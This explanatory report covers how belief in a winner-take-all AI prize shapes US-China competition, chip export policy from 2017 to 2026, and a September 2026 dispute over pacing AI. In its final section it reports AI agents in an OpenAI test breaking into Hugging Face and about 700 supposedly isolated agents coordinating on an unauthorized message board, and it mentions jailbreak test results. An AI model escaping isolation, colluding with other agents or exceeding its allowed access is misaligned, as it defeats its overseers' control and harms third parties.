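# How Belief in an AI Windfall Shapes Competition Between States and Investment in Safety

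## What the AI windfall is and how believing in it could affect safety

The AI windfall is the very large gain in wealth or power that governments, companies and researchers expect from building advanced AI, whether or not it ever arrives. They usually expect it to come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, or from superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds them. A few companies in the United States and China build most of today's frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), so most writing about the windfall concerns those two countries.

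How the windfall might affect safety depends heavily on who could collect it. If many countries can share the gains, a country that finishes a year late loses roughly a year of benefits. In a winner-take-all contest, nearly all the gain goes to whoever finishes first, so a country that spends a year on testing could lose the whole prize. President Trump expressed the winner-take-all view in September 2026, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

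### Why the winner might take everything

Strategists call the extreme outcome a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped popularize the term. People who expect such an advantage give two main reasons.

One reason to expect an AI windfall is that AI can speed up AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning. Once AI systems do most or all of the work of improving AI, human researchers no longer set the pace. Progress then depends on how good the best available AI is at research, and each improvement makes the next one come faster. A country that crosses this threshold with a small lead sees the lead grow, because its rival is doing research with weaker AI systems. In July 2026,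 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter stating that the companies were close to fully automating this research (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*). The signatories wanted the US government to build the capacity for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

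The second reason is that military or economic power could compound. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*) that superintelligence would give a military advantage comparable perhaps only to that of nuclear weapons. Amadori and colleagues list capabilities that such writers describe, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, huge drone swarms, and missile defenses good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. A country with these could force every other AI program to stop, which would make its lead permanent.

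The economic version does not require weapons. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the US research organization RAND, models two blocs that differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. A bloc learns how to improve its AI from wider use, and better AI encourages wider use. The income from that use also pays for more data centers. Neither feedback loop requires AI that improves itself. In some of the simulations, which covered thousands of combinations of assumptions, imitation and slow-moving investment closed the gap. In others, a modest early lead grew until the follower could no longer catch up. A lasting advantage is therefore possible in the model but far from guaranteed. The model also makes optimistic assumptions about AI. It assumes that AGI can replace human labor perfectly, and it leaves out loss of control, in which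 AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can reliably stop them.

Others doubt that a lead would last, or that it would be worth so much. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence at a reasonable cost, and that this could sometimes fail. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, notes that Chinese labs tend to trail American ones by only months. Drexel also recalls that many developers of the atomic bomb expected it to give America a lasting advantage, but the American monopoly lasted four years. People persuaded by the research argument can reply that atomic bombs did not design better bombs, whereas AI could help design better AI. The disagreement is about whether a leading state could use its AI to extend its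 lead faster than rivals could copy its advances.

### Sprinters, marathoners and skeptics

What a government should buy depends on whether it accepts the sprint framing, the view that AI competition has a finish line, that it is near, and that crossing it first decides the outcome. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes the policy Washington draws from this view as maximum acceleration at home and maximum denial of chips and technology to China.

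*Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, August 2025) divides people who work on AI and national security into three camps and works out what each would want.

| Camp | What it expects | What it would have the US government buy or support | What it would cut or avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinters | AGI soon, and probably permanent dominance for the first country to get it | Massive data centers for training models, any electricity that comes quickly, stocks of advanced chips, visas for elite researchers, protection of key people and sites | Other long-term defense programs, possibly including a new fighter jet and a new attack submarine |
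| Marathoners | Uneven gains, sector by sector, with no AGI by 2030 and possibly none ever | Smaller data centers near users, solar power, batteries and a bigger grid, science education, partnerships with allies and India | A concentration on training ever more capable models |
| Skeptics | AGI decades away, if it comes at all, and a risk of an investment bubble | Ships, long-range weapons, lessons in digital literacy | "Moonshots" such as AGI |

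Webster counted Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk among the sprinters, along with part of the US national security community. Most experts in both countries were marathoners. Webster recommended the marathoners' approach "for now", partly because a government can scale it up or down. The other reason was that AGI looked unlikely in the near term, though the employees who signed the letter a year later would have disputed that forecast.

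AI safety research appears on none of the three lists. The closest item is digital literacy, which the skeptics want mainly as a defense against misinformation. But a camp's forecast doesn't reliably show its attitude to safety, because people can expect an enormous prize soon and still want more caution in pursuing it. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed. Webster had listed all three as sprinters.

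### Using AI at home and selling it abroad

People who reject the sprint often say that "diffusion" is what counts, but they use the word for two different contests. In the diffusion framing, the gains go to the country that spreads AI most widely through its own economy and institutions. A hospital in Ohio that adopts AI helps the United States in this contest, whoever built the system. In the market-share framing, the winner is the country whose chips, models and services the rest of the world uses, so the United States benefits when a ministry in Kenya rents American computing power.

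Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, distinguish the race to work AI into the national economy from the race to build the world's AI infrastructure. They quote David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, whose test of victory was market share, with 80 percent of the world using American technology. Yet Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* uses the name "diffusion" for the same policy of exporting American hardware, software and standards.

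A country can do well at selling AI technology and poorly at using it. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) ranks the United States 21st in the world for AI use, with 31.3% of working-age Americans using it in the first quarter of 2026, against 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates. Yet American companies hold 50.4% of the world semiconductor market, although American demand was only 19.2% of the world total in 2024, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*. The institute is an advocacy group that favors exports, and its figures cover all chips, not only those for AI, but the gap between selling and using is still clear.

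Sales are also an incomplete measure of market share. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it, so the model can gain users abroad without earning its developer anything. Drexel sees cheap Chinese open-weight models gaining users internationally.

The framings also overlap in practice. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank that has made the case for promoting AI exports, expects companies to reinvest foreign revenue in research at home and so stay ahead at the frontier. A government could therefore chase market share to finance a sprint. For safety, the framings differ in how much a country loses by being late. Neither the diffusion framing nor the market-share framing has a point at which the race is won, so a few months of testing should mean losing only a few months of use or sales. The market-share framing gives more reason to hurry, because a foreign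 customer who builds on a rival's chips and software may not come back.

### Four ways of paying for safety

Safety investment means the money, staff and computing power that governments and companies devote to making AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, and the delays they accept for the same purpose. The British government, for example, funds the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models.

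Governments can also lose staff who work on AI safety. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), that meant dismissing most of the federal employees who worked on AI, including on AI safety.

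Computing power is less visible from outside. Chips testing one model cannot train the next. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the field's term "alignment tax" for this burden of computing and time. In September 2026, Amodei proposed another form, delay, which may be the greatest sacrifice of the four for anyone who believes in a finish line.

One form of safety investment cannot fully replace another. A company can hire a hundred safety researchers but give them too few chips, or too little time before a release. Governments can also require companies to invest in safety. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law, would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them.

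### From belief to less safety

The worry is that a state that believes the AI windfall is large and exclusive could value being first and therefore accept less safety. Its choices depend on what it believes about the prize, not only on the prize's true size. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute an all-out race to what states expect from being first. In an earlier RAND model, states likewise weigh the perceived benefits of moving first against the perceived risks.

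A calculation with invented numbers shows how the links connect. Suppose a country can release a powerful system now or spend six months testing it. Releasing now gives it a 60% chance of finishing first and a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing. Testing lowers the chance of finishing first to 40% and the chance of catastrophe to 5%. Winning is worth 100.

If the benefits spread and the loser still gets 90, testing has an expected value of 0.95 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 90), or 89.3. Releasing now is worth 86.4, so the country tests. If the loser gets only 10, testing is worth 43.7 and releasing now is worth 57.6, so the country skips the tests. The technology is equally dangerous in both cases. The decision changes because the winner's advantage, meaning how much better off the winner is than the loser when no catastrophe occurs, grows from 10 to 90.

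Rendall and colleagues fear that, in practice, the prospect of a rival turning a lead into dominance might push otherwise responsible people to cut corners. Aschenbrenner drew the opposite lesson, arguing that a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to work on safety, so racing ahead allows for caution later. That works only if the leading country chooses to use its lead that way, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would.

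The chain can break in three places. First, the belief may be false or insincere. A state that sincerely holds a false belief will still give up safety for a prize it could never have kept, but better evidence might change its mind. If companies instead talk about a race because they want contracts or lighter rules, the commercial motive reduces safety, rather than the belief, and correcting the forecast would not help much. Transformer gives an example from the fight over SB 1047, when a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would let China take the lead. The same article acknowledges that some advocates are sincere, and who benefits from an argument is only indirect evidence of who believes it.

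Talk of an AI race that begins as lobbying can also help start a real one. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, treated the rhetoric of a race as a risk separate from any actual race. Rendall and colleagues think that China, which does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, may feel compelled to start if the American narrative takes hold. These critiques are not fully independent, because Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work.

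The chain could also break because a catastrophe would destroy the prize too. If the danger of releasing now in the calculation above rises from 10% to 50%, testing becomes the better choice even when the loser gets only 10, by 43.7 to 32. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a more careful model by Fudenberg and Koh with the same pattern, in which racing can continue indefinitely when risk is low but not when it is high.

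This protection depends on how bad defeat seems. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. If defeat is scored at minus 50, worse than the catastrophe itself, releasing now is again the better choice, by 20 to 9.5, even with a 50% chance of disaster. Cold War slogans about preferring death to defeat expressed that ranking, though leaders would not necessarily act on it.

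Finally, safety work may speed adoption instead of slowing it. The calculation assumed that testing cuts the country's chance of finishing first by a third. If buyers avoid systems that fail or leak their data, the reduction would be smaller, and under the diffusion framing, where the gains come from wide use, the benefits of testing might even outweigh it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) observes that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, so fierce competition should encourage a good deal of it for many types of accident. The paper makes an exception for rare catastrophes, where it finds frontier companies neglecting the necessary research and cites a growing number of stories about companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers notice when a chatbot gives wrong answers every day, but they have no experience of a disaster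 that has not happened yet.

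## United States policy from denying China chips to selling them, 2017 to 2026

The sprint and market-share framings imply opposite policies on chip exports. Frontier models need enormous numbers of specialized chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. A government that expects a finish line should keep those chips from its rival, while one that judges victory by market share should sell them so that the rival's engineers build on American hardware. Since 2022 the United States has tried both policies, sometimes switching within months.

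### How the idea of a decisive prize reached Washington

Fear of losing an AI race took hold in Washington in 2017, after China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer reports that the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as important as the space race in a sponsored magazine article. It also reports that two years later the US defense secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military. People could share these fears without expecting a decisive prize, since military planners worry about falling behind in many technologies.

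In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, called for more federal research money, a large increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip technology. The commission clearly thought a lead was very valuable, but it expected the country to have to maintain that lead indefinitely, with no point at which the contest would end.

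The Biden administration imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, tightened them a year later. The official aim, given in the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was to keep China from modernizing its forces in ways that threaten the United States and its allies, a reason that would hold even if AGI never arrived.

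Evidence that officials also had AGI in mind comes from reporting about them. Transformer reported that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, senior members of the administration grew worried about AGI and the idea of a decisive strategic advantage became popular in policy circles. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's top officials came back to China. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke also cite reports that the controls were partly an attempt to secure an AGI lead. Ó hÉigeartaigh contributed to both the Transformer and Wire China accounts, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one alone.

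The first controls came a month before ChatGPT, so alarm about ChatGPT cannot have caused them. But some of the people involved had been thinking about advanced AI for years. Jason Matheny, for instance, had researched existential risk at Oxford before working for Schmidt's commission and then in the White House. The later alarm fits better with the administration's last major step, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which limited chip sales to much of the world.

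The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, openly stated its belief in an AI windfall in November 2024, when it recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project and dedicated to racing to AGI. The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the highest priority for AI in defense supply, but neither measure concerned safety.

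Two months later, Amodei and Pottinger (2025), in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, urged the incoming president to establish a "historic advantage" through faster development and strong export controls. Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They expected AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science and engineering by 2027.

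Advisers and executives said they believed AI offered a decisive prize, and some officials reportedly agreed, but the government justified the binding rules on narrower military grounds. Officials may have left AGI out because it would have sounded speculative in a legal text. They may also have disagreed among themselves and supported the same controls for different reasons.

### What the 2025 AI Action Plan counts as winning

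The Trump administration kept describing AI as a race but changed what winning meant. On July 23, 2025, the White House published *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which listed more than 90 actions for federal agencies. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Burrows criticized the plan for treating innovation as a zero-sum game. The plan's title supports that reading, as does its first sentence, which places the United States in a race for global dominance.

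According to the second sentence, which introduces a different test, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The third sentence compares the contest to the space race, which America won.

These sentences are hard to reconcile. Americans landed on the moon first, and no later Soviet mission could change that, but which country has the largest ecosystem of interdependent chips, models, applications and users can change every year. By this measure, a country that built AGI first but sold little of it could lose to one that built it months later. Burrows objects that AI has no clear endpoint like the moon landing, but the plan's measure of success doesn't require one. The plan does share the sprint framing's assumption of an exclusive prize, since only one country gets to set the standards.

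The administration's AI officials mostly favored gaining market share, which was how David Sacks defined victory. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If AGI isn't about to decide the contest, the United States has less reason to give up chip sales to slow China down.

The plan's recommendations for safety were mixed. The White House wanted to remove regulatory barriers, build data centers faster and discourage state AI laws. It also supported research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and government testing of frontier models for national security risks. This combination makes sense for a government that wants to sell AI, because research and testing can make a product more trustworthy, while a law that delays its release reduces sales. The plan also called for stronger enforcement of the controls on chips, so the administration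 was still trying both to sell technology and to deny it.

### Selling chips, then restricting them again

The first reversal concerned the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with Biden's controls. The Trump administration banned its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, in return for 15% of the revenue. Alleyne (2025), in *Trump Says the US Will 'Referee' Nvidia's Chip Talks with China*, reports that Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, citing its own security concerns. The revenue share is hard to explain under the sprint framing, because a 15% payment would not make up for selling China a chip that could help it win a decisive prize.

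Nvidia also wanted to sell China a version of Blackwell, then its newest generation of chips. Trump considered raising the request with President Xi Jinping when they met in South Korea on October 30, 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials opposed the request, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump Officials Torpedoed Nvidia's Push to Export AI Chips to China*, and Trump dropped the idea. Rubio and others argued that the sales would strengthen China's data centers and threaten national security.

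Less than six weeks later, on December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 and that AMD could sell the comparable MI325X. The US government would take a 25% fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The H200 was older than Blackwell but far more powerful than the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. Officials had previously worked from a presumption of denial, which means that they refused a license unless the applicant gave them a strong reason to grant it. They would now consider each application for these chips on its merits, subject to several conditions:

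- A seller could ship China and Macau no more than half as many units of a chip as it had shipped to customers in the United States.
- Exports could not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers needed.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export.
- Buyers had to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorized remote use, and the rules against military use still applied.

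The laboratory tests check whether a chip performs as the seller described. None of the conditions covers the safety of the models that Chinese companies would train on the chips. The limits on quantity protect American supply, but they would preserve an American lead in computing power only if China had few other sources of chips.

The government described the sales as a matter of market share. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Saif Khan, who had worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, thought they would greatly benefit China. He estimated in the News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* that the rule would allow the sale of about two million chips, with as much computing power as a typical American frontier AI company owned.

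By May 11, 2026 the US government had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military. Far fewer chips reached China, as Beijing restricted imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips. The Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and that several big internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000.

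This complicates both framings. Those who wanted to deny China the chips got part of what they wanted from the Chinese government, which also saw the danger in the dependence on American hardware that others hoped to create. In December 2025, days after Trump's announcement, Sacks said that China was rejecting the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy, according to an earlier headline repeated in Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. Chinese companies were much keener than their government and had ordered more than two million of the chips by the end of 2025.

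Chinese companies could also rent computing power. American law controlled the sale of chips, but a company in Beijing could still use chips in a Malaysian data center over the internet. In 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce Biden's AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it, but the replacement took well over a year. In that time, according to the Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centers that Chinese AI companies used. Guidance of May 31, 2026 confirmed that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries needed licenses to obtain advanced chips (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026), but companies could rent computing power without obtaining any chips.

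On November 16, 2026, the administration moved to restrict Chinese companies' renting of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that anyone supplying advanced chips needs a license if they know that the data center receiving them will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip speed. That equals roughly 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling of 21,000 units each, a small number for training a frontier model. Sellers also need licenses to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Online retailers and social media companies are exempt.

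*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, uses "super intelligence" as the administration's new name for AI. Like the Action Plan, it combines a promise to promote American technology around the world with a warning about threats to national security. It contains no claim that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest.

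Nvidia announced the next day that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, although it had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter. Its interim chief executive gave no reason, according to the Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that the older chips needed no further restrictions. On November 29 Trump repeated that China should not have Blackwell chips, according to the Straits Times' *US to tighten controls if chips reached China*. At the end of November, companies could still apply to sell H200s to China, but Nvidia was not shipping any.

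Competing beliefs about AI explain officials' arguments better than they explain the timing of policy. Lutnick opposed Blackwell sales in 2025, yet a year later he was stalling new curbs after Trump had approved action three times, according to unnamed sources in Caputo and Curi's *Scoop* (2026). The November rule came three days before Trump was due to meet Xi. Republic World's *US Tightens AI Chip Export Rules Ahead Of Trump-Xi Meeting* quotes Trump describing the dispute between Bessent and Lutnick in terms of diplomacy, with one hoping for good relations with Beijing and the other for a "blow-up".

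Chinese buyers also had some input. Nvidia's lawyer told members of Congress that the Commerce Department shared its proposed sales conditions with Nvidia in early 2026, and that Nvidia then passed on edits from Alibaba and ByteDance. The Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether the department adopted any of them.

### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

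Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued for tighter controls throughout these reversals. On December 2, 2025, its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, who had helped design the 2022 controls as a Biden official, asked a Senate subcommittee to resist H200 sales. Trump approved them six days later. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap in AI. The best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and their makers probably produced around a hundred times as many.

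Chhabra also used the market-share argument to oppose the sales. If American chips fill Chinese data centers around the world, those centers can offer Chinese models and applications to foreign customers, so America would sell more chips but lose sales of what runs on them. Chhabra compared this to 5G telephone networks, where in his account Western technology filled the gaps in China's supply chain until Chinese companies were strong enough to compete globally. Someone who cares about market share can therefore support denying China chips if they measure America's share of whole AI systems rather than of chips alone.

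Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, develops the case through two scenarios. In the first, the United States stops chip smuggling, closes off overseas data centers and prevents distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models, and the lead is growing. In the second, Washington leaves these routes open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer markets.

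The paper's argument starts from the premise that Chinese labs have talented researchers but need chips both to train models and to test new ideas. Anthropic expects the gap between American and Chinese labs to widen as AI does more of the research. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

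Anthropic argues that a longer lead over Chinese labs should also improve safety. When Chinese labs are close behind, it says, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic adds that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. In US government tests using a common technique for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

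The paper only partly fits the sprint framing. Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it counts adoption at home and sales abroad as separate parts of the contest. But it ranks model intelligence first and describes a brief opportunity to secure a lasting lead, so its practical advice is close to that of people who see the contest as a sprint. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it competes with Chinese labs.

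A common reply is that denial leads China to learn to do without American chips. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites research that Chinese suppliers were on course to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share fell from 34% to 21%. Anthropic answers that Beijing began subsidizing its chip industry years before the controls. Both sides' figures can be right, because a country can buy most of its AI servers from domestic suppliers and still have too few. The falling foreign share also doesn't show that American controls caused the change, because Beijing was itself keeping American chips out.

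A stronger reply is that even if controls work, they may do little for safety. In Anthropic's first scenario, several American companies still compete at the frontier, and a two-year lead over Chinese labs would do little to ease the pressure they put on each other. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke go further in The Wire China, arguing that the race to AGI is between American companies and that China serves as the justification. Anthropic says that a lead would give democracies time to set rules, but its recommendations cover chips, distillation and exports, and none would require a company to use the lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues raised the same doubt about Aschenbrenner's version of the argument.

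The two sides also disagree about cooperation. Anthropic thinks China will engage more productively on safety when America has a large advantage, while Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that US experts blame export controls for making joint work on AI governance harder. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI risks while most of the controls were still in force. This weakly supports Anthropic, because it shows that controls do not rule out talks. But the controls had not given America the lead of a year or more that Anthropic had in mind, so the agreement is only slight evidence about whether a larger lead would help.

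The second reply overlooks that a longer lead might still help by making it harder for American companies to argue that safety rules would hand the future to China.

### The race as an argument against rules

Companies have made that argument for years, and Transformer has collected many examples. In 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg appeared before senators after Facebook's Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, he warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2025 the Meta-funded American Edge Project ran advertisements about the AI race, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China pull ahead. Opponents of California's SB 1047 gave the same warning. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund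 that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it said would help China gain AI superiority.

Companies also cite the race when they want something from the government. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan, using the rivalry to argue for faster data center construction and looser copyright rules. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

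Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on the day he took office in January 2025, ending a requirement that developers of the most powerful models share safety test results with the government. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. Sacks said afterward that R1 proved Trump right, because the order had held back American companies without regard to what China would do. Trump can hardly have based the decision on a model released that day, so Sacks was using the race to defend a choice the president had already made.

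Companies tend to invoke the race to ask for policies that match what they sell. Nvidia, Anthropic and Meta all say that America must win, but the policies they recommend contradict one another. Nvidia makes chips and wants to export them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would rather they had fewer chips. Meta wants fewer state laws.

That pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't show that the speakers are insincere. People who expect AI to decide the balance of power may join AI companies for that reason. Matheny and other officials behind the 2022 controls had no chips or models to sell. Transformer, which grants that some advocates are sincere, discloses that its own main funder also supported two of the research organizations that shaped Biden's policy. Anthropic gave up some revenue in September 2025 when it barred majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world from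 using Claude, although the ban also keeps its models away from competitors.

The argument can gain support from the policies it produces, whatever its authors believe. Liu and Widder (2026) give DeepSeek as an example in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*. Controls led Nvidia to make weaker chips for China, DeepSeek trained a strong model on them, and American officials treated its success as a reason for more controls. Chinese state media cited the same model as proof that the controls had failed and that China should rely on itself. Liu and Widder show how each side can find evidence of a race in the other's response. The chips and the restrictions are real, so this does not show that the rivalry is imaginary.

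American talk of a race may also weaken people in China who want more caution. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

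## The September 2026 dispute over slowing AI development

For years, AI companies had cited the race with China as a reason to avoid rules. In September 2026, the head of a leading company agreed that the United States must stay ahead of China but still asked for a slowdown. President Trump refused within a day, and the Chinese government objected soon after. Since nearly everyone involved thought AI was an enormous prize, the dispute helps show what else determines whether people will accept delays for safety.

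### The Hugging Face break-in and Amodei's three steps

An OpenAI test in July 2026 triggered the dispute. The company was measuring how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could perform cyberattacks, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

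Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on September 12 with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was the break-in, and the second was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

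Amodei saw little point in a slowdown when others proposed one in 2023, because researchers could not have done much with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out serious cyberattacks, so researchers could learn little from them about how dangerous systems would behave. By 2026 models were capable enough to study, and he believed that an extra year or two of alignment work before they reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other uses for the time, including more testing and research into what happens inside models.

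He proposed three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as how the finished models behave. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
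3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported Amodei. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed the risks as overblown.

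### The refusals in Washington and Beijing

Trump replied on September 13 that "whoever wins AI wins". The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he also called the warnings a hoax and said that robots would not take over the world. Trump therefore believed both that AI offered a prize only one side could win and that the danger was small. The Associated Press adds that he expected winning to help with any risks.

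House Speaker Mike Johnson took the danger more seriously. He wanted "some guardrails" to keep AI from running away, and he proposed bringing industry leaders together to work them out. But he opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us", and said Congress would lose the race if it rushed into regulation. Of all the refusals, Johnson's comes closest to what worries safety researchers, which is that someone sees a danger and accepts more of it because of a rival.

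Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in an interview in May, during a summit in Beijing, that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and that the lead was why Beijing would discuss guardrails at all (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). On this view, the lead is bargaining power, and a country that gives it up to work on safety also loses influence over its rival.

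David Sacks, by then co-chair of a White House advisory council on science and technology, objected on grounds unrelated to China. He told the companies that if their unreleased models frightened them, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He accused them of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals. He also thought they feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

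Sacks was right that no law stopped a single company from slowing down. But a company that did so alone would lose ground to its American competitors, so Amodei wanted them to slow down together. Sacks also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the companies "to agree not to build it". Competition law tends to forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so his suggestion may need the government help that he told the companies to stop asking for.

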